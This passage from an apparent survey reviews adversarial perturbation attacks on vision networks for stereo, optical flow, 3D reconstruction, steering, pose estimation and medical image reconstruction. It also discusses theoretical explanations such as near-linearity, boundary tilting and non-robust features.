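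Separate patterns may therefore help explain why universal perturbations worked on stereo. The universal attack by Schrodi and colleagues follows their patch procedure, which puts the same pattern at the same place in both frames. Such a pattern is mainly evidence that nothing has moved. However, Schmalfuss and colleagues tried both separate and shared patterns on optical flow, with an average colour change of 0.5%, and found little difference. RAFT's average predicted motion fell from about 32 pixels to 28.9 with separate patterns and 28.5 with a shared one. But their attack aimed to make the network predict zero motion, which a shared pattern already favours.

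The effort spent on the search may matter too, since Schrodi and colleagues used only five gradient steps. The studies also used different networks and training data, so the results do not establish that optical flow is inherently safer than stereo.

Berger and colleagues also changed the networks to see which parts protected them. They replaced 25 of PSMNet's ordinary filters with deformable convolutions, which learn where to sample the features instead of using a fixed grid. The share of wrong pixels fell from 88% to 52%, and adding explicit matching reduced it to 39%. They computed new perturbations for each version, so the improvement wasn't just because old perturbations failed to transfer.

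### Reconstruction from several photographs

Recent networks build a model of the whole scene rather than only matching two images. One such model is a Gaussian splat, a cloud of coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. Earlier methods optimised the ellipsoids separately for each scene, but feed-forward networks predict them directly from a few photographs.

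Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSplat*, attacked three of these networks, each with two input photographs. In the white-box setting, ordinary projected gradient descent made the reconstruction quality collapse. They also developed two black-box attacks that need only the network's output. They reduced the number of values to search by dividing each photograph into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and changing only the 9 of 64 frequency components in each block that describe slow changes in brightness.

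With a budget of 8/255, the attacks made pictures drawn from the reconstruction much worse. LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, rose from 0.23 to as much as 0.58 for the network DepthSplat, from 0.17 to 0.55 for NoPoSplat and from 0.27 to 0.59 for AnySplat. The attacks were slow, running for 10,000 rounds of 40 random samples each, which implies at least 400,000 queries to the network.

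On one indoor scene, the signal-to-noise ratio of DepthSplat's pictures was 23.7 decibels at a budget of 2/255, 6.0 at 4/255 and 4.4 at 8/255. At 16/255 it rose to 7.2, although the pictures were almost entirely white. The original scene had many pale surfaces, so a blank white picture matched it more closely, pixel by pixel, than a dark and distorted one.

These failures may come from something other than matching. DepthSplat also uses features from a network that estimates depth from one image, and any network given only two photographs has to fill in parts of the scene that neither shows.

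The tests on VGGT give a more direct comparison. VGGT is a transformer that takes one or more photographs and predicts camera positions, depth maps and a cloud of points on the scene's surfaces. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked it with random noise, a universal perturbation and projected gradient descent. They also trained a generator, a network that produces a new perturbation for each set of photographs in a single pass. The table shows how far each attack moved the point cloud for photographs of everyday objects. The measure is the Chamfer distance, which is based on the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other.

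| Perturbation | 1 photograph | 8 photographs | 25 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gradient descent, 20 steps per scene | 1.89 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| Generator | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.05 |

More photographs gave no visible protection, even though 25 views constrain an object's shape far more than one. The distance measure may not show a small benefit, because the attacks were designed to shrink the whole point cloud to a single point, and once it has nearly collapsed, the distance can hardly grow.

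The universal perturbation was no more effective than noise, as in the flow experiments. Song and colleagues think one fixed pattern can't adapt to the geometry of different scenes. But they used this perturbation as a baseline for their own generator, and its failure doesn't rule out a stronger universal attack, such as one designed for matching, as the stereo tiles were.

A simpler version of the generator, which couldn't share information between views, produced weaker attacks as the number of photographs increased. With 32 photographs, VGGT recovered fragmented but recognisable shapes. The full generator coordinates its changes across all the photographs, and its attack did not weaken in this way.

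## What happens when the output is a single number or a restored image?

Perturbations can also mislead networks that output a steering angle, locate a person's joints, colour a grey photograph or reconstruct a medical scan. The steering result is weaker evidence than the others because it relies on visible fog. For medical scans, researchers disagree about whether networks are less stable than the classical methods they might replace.

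### Steering angles in fog

Machiraju and Balasubramanian trained a generator, a network that turns clear road scenes into foggy ones. Training rewarded the generator for making realistic fog and for changing a chosen steering network's output by at least 29 degrees. On average, the fog moved the predicted steering-wheel angle by 104 degrees for the AutoPilot network and 108 degrees for the Comma AI network. The two networks' typical error on clear images was about 12 or 13 degrees.

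Both the presence and the design of the fog affected the predicted steering. A second generator was trained to make fog but not to change the steering. The angles predicted in its fog differed from those predicted in the first generator's fog by an average of 62 degrees for AutoPilot and 44 degrees for Comma AI.

The fog typically changed a pixel value by about 55 brightness steps, seven times the common limit of 8. Machiraju and Balasubramanian didn't test small perturbations, so their experiment doesn't show whether an invisible change would affect the steering. Training the steering networks on foggy images cut the average deviation to about 10 degrees. But the test fog seems to have come from the original generator, and a new one trained against the improved networks might cause larger deviations.

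### Joint positions

Human pose estimation locates joints such as knees and elbows in a photograph. Some networks output each joint's coordinates directly. Others output a heatmap for each joint, which scores every position, and take the highest-scoring position as the joint's location.

*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) compared networks that output heatmaps with networks that output coordinates, using the same backbone, and found the heatmap networks significantly more robust. Under an untargeted attack, a heatmap network kept 17.3% of its clean score, noticeably more than the coordinate network did.

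Part of this advantage may arise because the attack raises a loss that doesn't closely track the score. The score counts joints placed close enough to their true position, so an attack that increases the coordinate error lowers the score directly. The heatmap loss compares the whole map with a smooth bump around the true position, so an attacker can raise it by changing other parts of the map without moving the map's highest point. An attack on segmentation can similarly raise the loss without producing more wrong labels.

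Heatmaps don't guarantee robustness either. The least robust network in the comparison, Chained Predictions, uses heatmaps but bases its prediction for each joint on the joints it has already located, so one error can lead to others. The survey *Vision-Based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning* (2023) cites an attack that reduced the share of joints placed correctly by another heatmap network, Hourglass, from 89.4% to 0.57%. It also reports that predictions for the head and neck withstand attacks better than those for hips, knees and ankles.

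### A penalty on unstable outputs

Nguyen and Raff attribute adversarial examples in regression to numerical instability, meaning that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. They added a penalty for such changes to the training loss:

(y − f(x))² + λ · Ω

Here y is the correct answer for the training example x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty Ω. To compute Ω, they add 100 random changes Δ to x and average

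(f(x) − f(x + Δ))², counted only if |f(x) − f(x + Δ)| > |y − y′|

where y′ is the correct answer for the nearest other training example. The size of the random changes depends on the distance to that neighbour. Suppose a house costs $300,000 and its nearest neighbour in the data costs $310,000. A random change that moves the predicted price by $8,000 adds nothing to the penalty, but one that moves it by $15,000 adds the square of the full $15,000.

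The inputs were tables of numbers, not images. Even the "CT Slices" data set contains only 384 numbers per scan, taken from histograms of where bone and air lie. Nguyen and Raff scaled the inputs and let the attacker change each scaled value by up to 0.1. The table gives the mean squared error before and after 10 steps of projected gradient descent.

| Quantity to predict | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | With penalty, clean | With penalty, attacked |
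|---|---|---|---|---|
| House price | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Number of murders in a community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 |
| Position of a CT slice in the body | 94 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
| Risk score of a computer program | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 |
| Wear of a ship's compressor | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 |

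The penalty reduced the error under attack on all six data sets, but this doesn't always mean the network became more robust. On the murder data, the error under attack fell by a factor of seven, mainly because the network became more accurate without an attack. The attack had raised the ordinary network's error by only 9%. On the ship turbine data, the penalty made almost no difference. An older penalty, which acts on the gradient of the loss, worked better on the computer program data and left an error of 0.157.

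Nguyen and Raff also checked whether the attacks worked best where the correct answers were large or where training examples were sparse. Neither factor explained the results consistently, so they concluded that numerical instability was the best explanation available. But instability in this sense means nearly the same thing as vulnerability, so it doesn't explain why training produces unstable functions.

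The method may also be less suitable for images. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that averaging over random changes may miss the region where adversarial examples lie. An image can have hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so a few random changes are very unlikely to resemble the worst one.

### Copying an image and colouring it

Balda and colleagues tested their attacks on autoencoders, which compress and reproduce an image, and on a network that adds colour to grey photographs. The autoencoder for handwritten digits removed random noise but did not remove an adversarial perturbation. An autoencoder for small colour photographs withstood changes to a single pixel, but changes to 100 of the image's 1,024 pixels damaged the output considerably more than random changes did.

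The colouring network was much more sensitive. It gave clearly different colours to nearly identical grey images, and repeated attack steps raised the squared error more than tenfold. Balda and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are somewhat robust but that other regression networks may not be. They averaged their results over only 20 images per data set.

The difference may lie partly in the tasks. An autoencoder's input contains everything its output should show, but a grey photograph doesn't determine the colours of the scene. The colouring network has to infer them from what it learned in training. Medical image reconstruction poses the same difficulty.

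### False structures in medical scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures frequency components rather than pixels. Each component describes how strongly a particular pattern of stripes is present in the image. Measuring only some of them makes the scan faster, but a reconstruction method must then work out the image from incomplete data.

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks for MRI and computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs images from X-ray measurements. For an image x, a scanner A and a network f, they searched for a perturbation r that maximised

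½‖f(A(x + r)) − p‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

where p is either the true image or the network's original reconstruction. The first term rewards damage to the output, and the second discourages large perturbations without setting a fixed limit.

Perturbations caused severe errors in four of the image reconstruction networks tested. In Deep MRI, a perturbation invisible to the eye produced false structures that looked anatomically plausible. Larger perturbations, still almost invisible, distorted the scan so badly that a doctor would probably reject it, which makes the plausible errors more dangerous in practice. In AUTOMAP, a small heart shape added to a brain scan gradually disappeared as the perturbation grew.

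Antun and colleagues gave the same perturbed data to classical methods, which look for an image with a simple structure that fits the measurements. The perturbations hardly affected these methods, which suggested that the errors came from the networks and not from the reconstruction problem itself.

Resistance to tiny perturbations did not predict other kinds of reliability. Deep MRI faithfully reproduced card symbols and letters that it had never seen in training, but a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses erased the symbols and letters. Of the five networks that could accept additional measurements, three produced worse images when given them.

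### Why incomplete measurements cause instability

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, attribute the instability to information the scanner discards. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner measures their sum. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1.01) are very different, but their measurements are nearly equal, at 1 and 1.01.

A network that restores both images correctly has to change its output by about 1.42 when the measurement changes by 0.01, which magnifies the change about 142 times. A measurement error of 0.01 is therefore enough to move the bright pixel from one side to the other. A method that always divides the sum equally would give (0.5, 0.5) and (0.505, 0.505). This method is very stable but misses the true image by about 0.7 in both cases.

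The same reasoning applies to any reconstruction method, whether or not it uses a neural network. This includes methods that must produce an image that fits the measurements, because both images in the example fit their own measurements exactly.

A real scanner leaves much of the image undetermined. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values. If the scanner measures a quarter as many frequency components, the image can change in 49,152 independent ways without changing the measurements. A network is likely to be unstable if it learns to restore two clearly different training images that have nearly the same measurements.

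Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated tumour. Adding the tumour changed the image about 72 times as much as it changed the measurements. They trained a network to reconstruct the image with and without the tumour. One small perturbation of the measurements then made the network add a tumour where there was none, and another made it remove the tumour. The classical method they compared it with was stable but failed to show the tumour even without a perturbation.

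Random noise can also damage a reconstruction, without a carefully computed attack. In one test that added random noise to the input of Deep MRI, the worst of 100 results, picked by eye, contained a false dark area.

### Are networks less stable than classical methods?

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They argued that reconstruction has no decision boundary like a classifier's, and that stable algorithms already exist for many reconstruction problems. They trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that seeks an image with few changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. This method is provably stable under suitable conditions.

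They computed a separate worst-case perturbation for each method, including the classical one. U-Net improves a rough initial reconstruction in a single pass, while ItNet alternates between improving the image and correcting it to fit the measurements. The table shows the error as a percentage of the true image's Euclidean norm and the noise level as a percentage of the norm of the measurements.

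| Test | Total variation | U-Net | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ellipses, no noise | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Simulated ellipses, 8% random noise | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Simulated ellipses, 8% adversarial noise | 20.7 | 20.4 | 19.0 |
| Knee scans, no noise | 8.4 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Knee scans, 2.5% adversarial noise | 13.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

Adversarial noise harmed the images much more than random noise did for every method, but the networks did no worse than the classical method, and on knee scans they did better. Strong perturbations made the networks add false ellipses to the simulated images. When Genzel and colleagues gave the perturbation computed for ItNet to the classical method, the same ellipses appeared, so the network was not simply inventing them. The attack had put real evidence for them into the measurements.

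The two groups' results are compatible to a large extent because their tests differed in several ways:

- **Choice of perturbation.** Antun and colleagues computed perturbations only for the networks, so their test doesn't reveal the classical methods' own worst case.
- **Measure of damage.** Antun and colleagues judged the images by eye, while Genzel and colleagues averaged the error over all pixels. In a knee scan of 320 by 320 pixels, a false spot 10 pixels wide and high, with an error equal to the image's typical brightness, would raise U-Net's error only from 8.2% to about 8.8%. A doctor might still mistake it for a lesion.
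- **Training.** Genzel and colleagues added random noise to the training measurements. Without it, ItNet's error on handwritten digits rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise. They suspected that the networks tested by Antun and colleagues had lacked such training, but AUTOMAP's training data did include noise, so this can't explain every failure.

The measurement pattern also matters. Most of the tests on knee scans measured frequencies along lines radiating from the centre. When Genzel and colleagues used parallel lines instead, perturbations produced visible streaks with both the classical and the learned method, even though the scanner collected more data. This supports Gottschling and colleagues' explanation, since the parallel lines leave certain vertical features nearly unmeasured.

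Genzel and colleagues also attached a digit classifier to each reconstruction method. Small perturbations of the measurements caused wrong labels, although the reconstructed digits remained recognisable. This happened with the classical method too, so a stable reconstruction doesn't protect an automated diagnosis based on it.

*Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) gives a theoretical result that suggests how both sides could be right. It finds that networks can be very robust when the noise is strong, but seem unable to be both stable and highly accurate when the noise is very weak. Training with noise may work because it discourages a network from separating images whose measurements are almost the same.

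### False details without an attacker

Recent work focuses more on hallucinations, which are realistic details in a reconstruction that are absent from the real object. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) produces them deliberately, but they also occur in ordinary use. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) cites a case where a learned method inserted false cartilage damage into a joint scan.

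*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a method for faster MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. Most of these were not necessarily false anatomy, but in two patients, artefacts resembled lesions that other scans ruled out.

Iagaru and colleagues extend the earlier theory to scanners whose measurements are not a linear function of the image. They calculate the greatest distance between any two realistic images that fit the same measurement, allowing for noise. If a method's outputs are realistic and fit the measurement, it cannot add a false detail larger than this distance. The calculation needs a model of the scanner and a set of realistic images, but not the true image behind the measurement.

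Too much stability provably makes some false details unavoidable. When different images produce similar measurements, a method that gives almost the same answer for all those measurements must be wrong for some of the images. Making a network less sensitive therefore protects against sudden changes in its output, but can't recover details that the scanner didn't measure.

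## Does near-linear behaviour in high dimensions explain the vulnerability?

Near-linear behaviour explains how tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the output, in both regression and classification. It does not explain why training produces networks sensitive to such changes. Networks with an output for every pixel also behave less linearly than this explanation requires.

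### Adding up small changes

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered throughout the space of images, and that only a highly non-linear network could produce such pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If w is the list of weights, x the image and η the perturbation, the output is

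w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Under a max-norm budget of ε, the worst perturbation is the gradient-sign step, which here gives every change the sign of its weight. It raises the output by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Suppose all the weights have the same magnitude and the weight vector has length 1, so that each weight has magnitude 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. With a budget of 8/255, changing a single value can change the output by about 0.00008, but changing every value in the direction given by the sign of its weight changes the output by about 12.2. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the output would typically change by about 0.03. The aligned perturbation is about 388 times as effective, although both perturbations change every value by the same amount.

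This calculation doesn't require a decision boundary, so the output shifts by 12.2 units whether it is a class score, a steering angle or a distance.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers keep deep networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. For example, ReLU, a widely used non-linear function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They also traced a network's class scores for an image of one digit as they increased the strength of a gradient-sign perturbation. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of strengths, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets.

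RBF networks are less linear and respond strongly only to inputs that resemble a stored pattern. In a one-step attack on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. An RBF network misclassified 55.4%, with an average confidence of only 1.2% in those mistakes. RBF networks generalise poorly, so they are not a practical replacement.

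### Linear models without adversarial examples

Whether a shift of 12.2 matters depends on how much the output normally varies from image to image. If the weights have random signs and the pixel values vary independently by about 0.25, the output also varies by about 0.25, and the attack shifts it by nearly 50 times as much. But if all the weights are positive, the output is 388 for a white image and 0 for a black one, and the attack shifts it by only 3% of that difference.

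A linear model with 10,000 inputs need not have adversarial examples. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) trained a linear classifier on 100 by 100 pixel images with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right half. The classifier ignored the noise and gave every pixel on the right about the same weight. To change the label of a black image, an attacker has to lighten the right half to at least mid-grey, which a person would notice.

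They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, once at 28 by 28 pixels and once at 200 by 200. Both misclassified 2.7% of the clean digits. Making them misclassify 99% took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at either size, so having 50 times as many pixels did not help the attacker. These perturbations were clearly visible and looked like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs are often invisible and look like noise.

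Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary tilts. Images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put a large weight on a direction with little variation and still label ordinary images correctly, but its boundary then runs close to them. In one example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data, but after the tilt, a point one unit out along the high-variance direction is only 0.16 units from the boundary, down from 0.99.

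The tilted-boundary explanation refines the linear argument more than it replaces it, because a tilted boundary can still be flat. The same mechanism works in regression, which has no decision boundary. Suppose a linear regression model gives a weight of 10 to a direction in which ordinary images vary by only 0.001. That weight typically changes predictions on ordinary images by 0.01, which training may not correct. A perturbation of length 0.1 in the same direction changes the output by 1.

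In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, strong tilting was a form of overfitting, and a sufficient penalty on large weights prevented it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also works by removing the tilt.

### Does a larger image make the attack easier?

Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that if the average size of the weights stays the same, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this estimate. Before training, programmers usually set the weights to random values with a variance proportional to 1/n, so that signals keep a similar strength from layer to layer. A typical weight then shrinks as 1/√n, and the shift grows only as √n. In the example above, doubling the image's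 width and height would raise the shift from 12.2 to 24.3 rather than 48.7. The weights would have to shrink as 1/n to stop the growth.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this square-root growth holds for many kinds of untrained network, almost regardless of architecture. To test whether it survives training, they enlarged small photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained separate classifiers on each size, all with the same number of weights. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size, but the sum of the absolute gradient values grew in proportion to √n, and networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable. Adversarial training weakened this dependence and could almost remove it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

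This can be reconciled with the result for enlarged digits. Copying pixels adds no information, so a model can average the copies and keep its total weight constant. The linear classifiers trained by Tanay and Griffin probably did something similar, while the deep networks started from random weights and training did not fully correct them.

Some researchers blame the distribution of the images instead of the network. If images filled a high-dimensional sphere evenly, any boundary between two large classes would pass close to almost every image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that real images are not spread evenly, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The argument also depends on a boundary between classes, so it can't explain failures in regression. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*,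 found that adversarial examples consistently become easier to construct as the number of input dimensions grows. They left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

For linear regression, the effect of dimension depends on how the inputs scale. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) studied models fitted to many noisy measurements of 20 underlying variables. The error under a max-norm attack grew in proportion to the number of parameters with one scaling and stayed almost constant with another. Under a Euclidean-norm attack, the error fell with both scalings. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, considered only perturbations that leave the true label unchanged, and also found that the effect of extra parameters depends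 on the setting and the measure of vulnerability.

### Proofs for random networks

Several theorems show that networks with random weights have adversarial examples close to most inputs. The simplest case is a linear model whose weight vector has length 1 and a random direction. If an image has n values and length √n, the output is typically about 1, so a perturbation of length about 1 can reverse its sign. For an image with 150,528 values, that is about 0.26% of the image's length.

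Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any given image and most choices of weights, an attacker can flip the output's sign by following the gradient for a distance of about 1/√n of the image's length, up to a logarithmic factor.

Later work weakened the conditions:

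- Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough in a two-layer network. With a smooth non-linear function, the gradient has a length of about 1 and changes by only about 1/√n over a step of length 1, so the network is almost linear at that scale.
- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks with a fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others.
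- Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed many other non-linear functions. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction.

These theorems apply directly to regression, because the networks output a single real number. Bartlett and colleagues construct a perturbation that reverses the output's sign without reducing its magnitude, so the output changes by at least twice its original magnitude.

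However, random weights describe a network before training, and there is less evidence for trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to separate odd from even digits. For most images, they found an adversarial example only a few units away, while the images had a length of 28. Montanari and Wu cite a proof for trained two-layer networks, but it covers at most √n training examples, or 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. They also show that a random network with enough layers can be almost constant, in which case it has no adversarial examples.

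### Curvature and iterated attacks

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation by computing exactly where a classifier changes from one linear function to another. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its gradient-sign perturbation should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and a path in the gradient-sign direction crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

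This conclusion is too strong, because the number of regions does not show how much the slope changes between them. A function whose slope goes from 1.00 to 1.02 to 0.99 has three regions but is almost a straight line. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues allows the gradient of a ReLU network to change abruptly, as long as the total change is small compared with the gradient.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that the linear explanation has difficulty accounting for the success of iterated attacks. If a classifier's loss rose linearly with the size of the perturbation, one full-sized step would raise it as much as many small ones. A large gain from iteration therefore shows that the loss curves somewhere within the perturbation budget.

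But each small step can still work as the linear argument describes. For the image with 150,528 values, an attacker could divide the budget of 8/255 into ten steps. If the attacker recomputes the signs before every step and the weights keep their size, each step adds about 1.2, for a total of 12.2. If the attacker computes the signs only once and another 5% of the weights change sign after each step, the changes to the corresponding values start to work against the attack. The first step still adds 1.2, but the tenth adds only 0.1, and the total is 6.7. Recomputing the signs nearly doubles the total because the function curves, but each step still works by adding up thousands of small, aligned changes.

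The size of the budget matters too. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the image by at least 3% of its length, about twelve times the distance in the random linear example. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used budgets of at most 0.5% of the brightness range and found that the size of a network's gradients closely predicted its vulnerability. Training on one-step perturbations also gave about the same balance of accuracy and robustness as training on iterated ones. These results support near-linearity for small changes to a classifier's input, but not necessarily for large ones.

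Training can also add curvature. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on one-step perturbations, which cut its error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that iterated attacks still defeat networks trained this way, as Bubeck and colleagues note.

### Many outputs sharing one perturbation

In a dense prediction network, each output has its own weights, but all outputs share the same perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that even with only a few class scores, one perturbation usually can't align with every weight vector.

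This limit could be severe. Suppose a linear network predicts a 224 by 224 depth map, and each of its 50,176 outputs has a weight vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. A perturbation of 8/255 per input value has a Euclidean length of 12.2, and the squared output shifts can sum to at most the square of that length. The typical shift is therefore at most 12.2/√50,176, or about 0.054 per output. Random noise of the same size gives about 0.031, so the best attack would be less than twice as effective as noise, because there are only three input values per output.

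*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives the same square-root rule for networks that perform several tasks at once. If an attacker targets M independent tasks, the tasks' gradients partly cancel, so vulnerability to small perturbations falls as 1/√M.

Real dense networks are far more vulnerable than this calculation suggests. Random noise barely affected the stereo networks that Wong and colleagues tested, while attacks with the same budget made most or all pixels wrong. If the networks are nearly linear, the weight vectors for different pixels must therefore overlap heavily. Such overlap is plausible because neighbouring pixels share most of their features and the distances in a scene depend on common cues. If all the weight vectors were identical, one perturbation would shift every output by 12.2.

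If the linear account is right, attackers should be able to move all outputs together easily but find it harder to move each one differently. The depth results fit this prediction, since rescaling the predicted depth of a street scene took a smaller change to the image than mirroring it. But scale could also be easier to change because a single image doesn't determine it, so the results don't prove that the networks are linear.

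### Tests on depth, stereo and optical flow

In depth estimation, scaling a perturbation produced graded effects, and opposite perturbations nearly cancelled when added together. This is the strongest sign of near-linearity in a dense network. But a network that was linear everywhere would have the same Jacobian for every image, so a given perturbation would shift the output by the same amount on all of them, and a universal perturbation would be as powerful as one computed for a single image.

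The flow network RAFT and the reconstruction network VGGT clearly do not have the same Jacobian for every image. Universal perturbations had little effect on either, while perturbations computed for individual inputs caused large errors. Both networks may still be nearly linear around each image. Universal perturbations worked much better on stereo and segmentation networks, which suggests that the sensitive directions of those networks change less from image to image.

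The design of matching networks may explain part of the difference. A correlation layer multiplies the features of the two images, so doubling both sets of features quadruples the matching score. The layer is linear in either image's features alone but not in both together, so the network isn't linear in the image pair even if all its other parts are linear. AANet also has a correlation layer, but the universal stereo tiles still worked against it, so multiplying features doesn't rule out universal perturbations.

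One-step attacks also did less damage than iterated ones in most of the dense tests. In the stereo experiments with a budget of 0.02, a single step caused about 48% of the damage that 40 steps caused for AANet, 59% for DeepPruner and 97% for PSMNet, counting only pixels that were correct before the attack. PSMNet's figure may be high only because the measure is capped at 100% wrong pixels. For depth, the single-step attack by Zhang and colleagues was much weaker than their strongest attacks.

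These gaps suggest that the networks are nonlinear within the perturbation budgets used, but they are weaker evidence of this than the same gaps would be for a two-class classifier. Squared error is nonlinear even when the network is linear, so a single-step attack can fall far short of the maximum error on a linear network with several outputs, as in the earlier Jacobian example.

A regression network with a single output avoids this problem. If the network is linear and already has some error, one gradient-sign step that increases the error is the worst possible perturbation. Comparing one-step and many-step attacks on such a network, at several budgets, would test the linear account much more directly. Nguyen and Raff attacked single-output networks, but the errors they reported are for ten-step attacks on tables of numbers, not images.

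### Where the sensitive weights come from

The linear argument explains how an attacker can exploit a network's weights, but not why training produces those weights. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that resists small perturbations, but ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one.

Networks with random starting weights already have large total gradients, and training may leave much of this sensitivity in place. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and suggest that networks may revert to their initial behaviour away from the training data. In the boundary tilting account, ordinary images also do little to limit the weights in directions where the images hardly vary. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues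 that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but that how a network packs its features together determines which directions are sensitive.

Linearity alone doesn't explain transfer either, because near-linear networks can share all of their adversarial examples or almost none. Suppose two linear models each have 150,528 weights of equal size, and an attacker computes a perturbation for one of them. If the models' weights agree in sign no more often than chance, the perturbation typically shifts the other model's output by 0.03. If 60% of the signs agree, it shifts the output by 2.4. If all of them agree, it shifts the output by 12.2, as much as it shifts the first model's.

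To explain why perturbations transfer between networks, Goodfellow and colleagues also had to assume that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They tested this on handwritten digits with perturbations computed for a deep network. When a linear classifier also misclassified a perturbed digit, it chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Most of the depth perturbations described earlier worked poorly on other networks, so either the depth networks do not share such a linear part or the attacks relied mainly on something else.

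## Do non-robust features explain it outside classification?

Image classifiers learn some patterns that predict the correct label on ordinary photographs but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Experiments on classifiers show that standard attacks exploit these non-robust features, although some adversarial examples don't involve them. The same reasoning works in principle for networks that output distances or angles, but no one seems to have published a direct test on them.

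The linear argument doesn't explain why training produces sensitive weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the sensitive patterns are useful for classification. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not a person could see it.

### Useful and robustly useful features

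Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They consider two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst permitted perturbation δ of each image:

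E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose two features both average 0.8 for dogs and −0.8 for cats, and an attacker can move the first by 0.1 and the second by 2. The first feature's correlation with the label falls to 0.7, but the second's falls to −1.2, so it now indicates the wrong animal. Both features are equally useful on clean images, so ordinary training does not favor the first.

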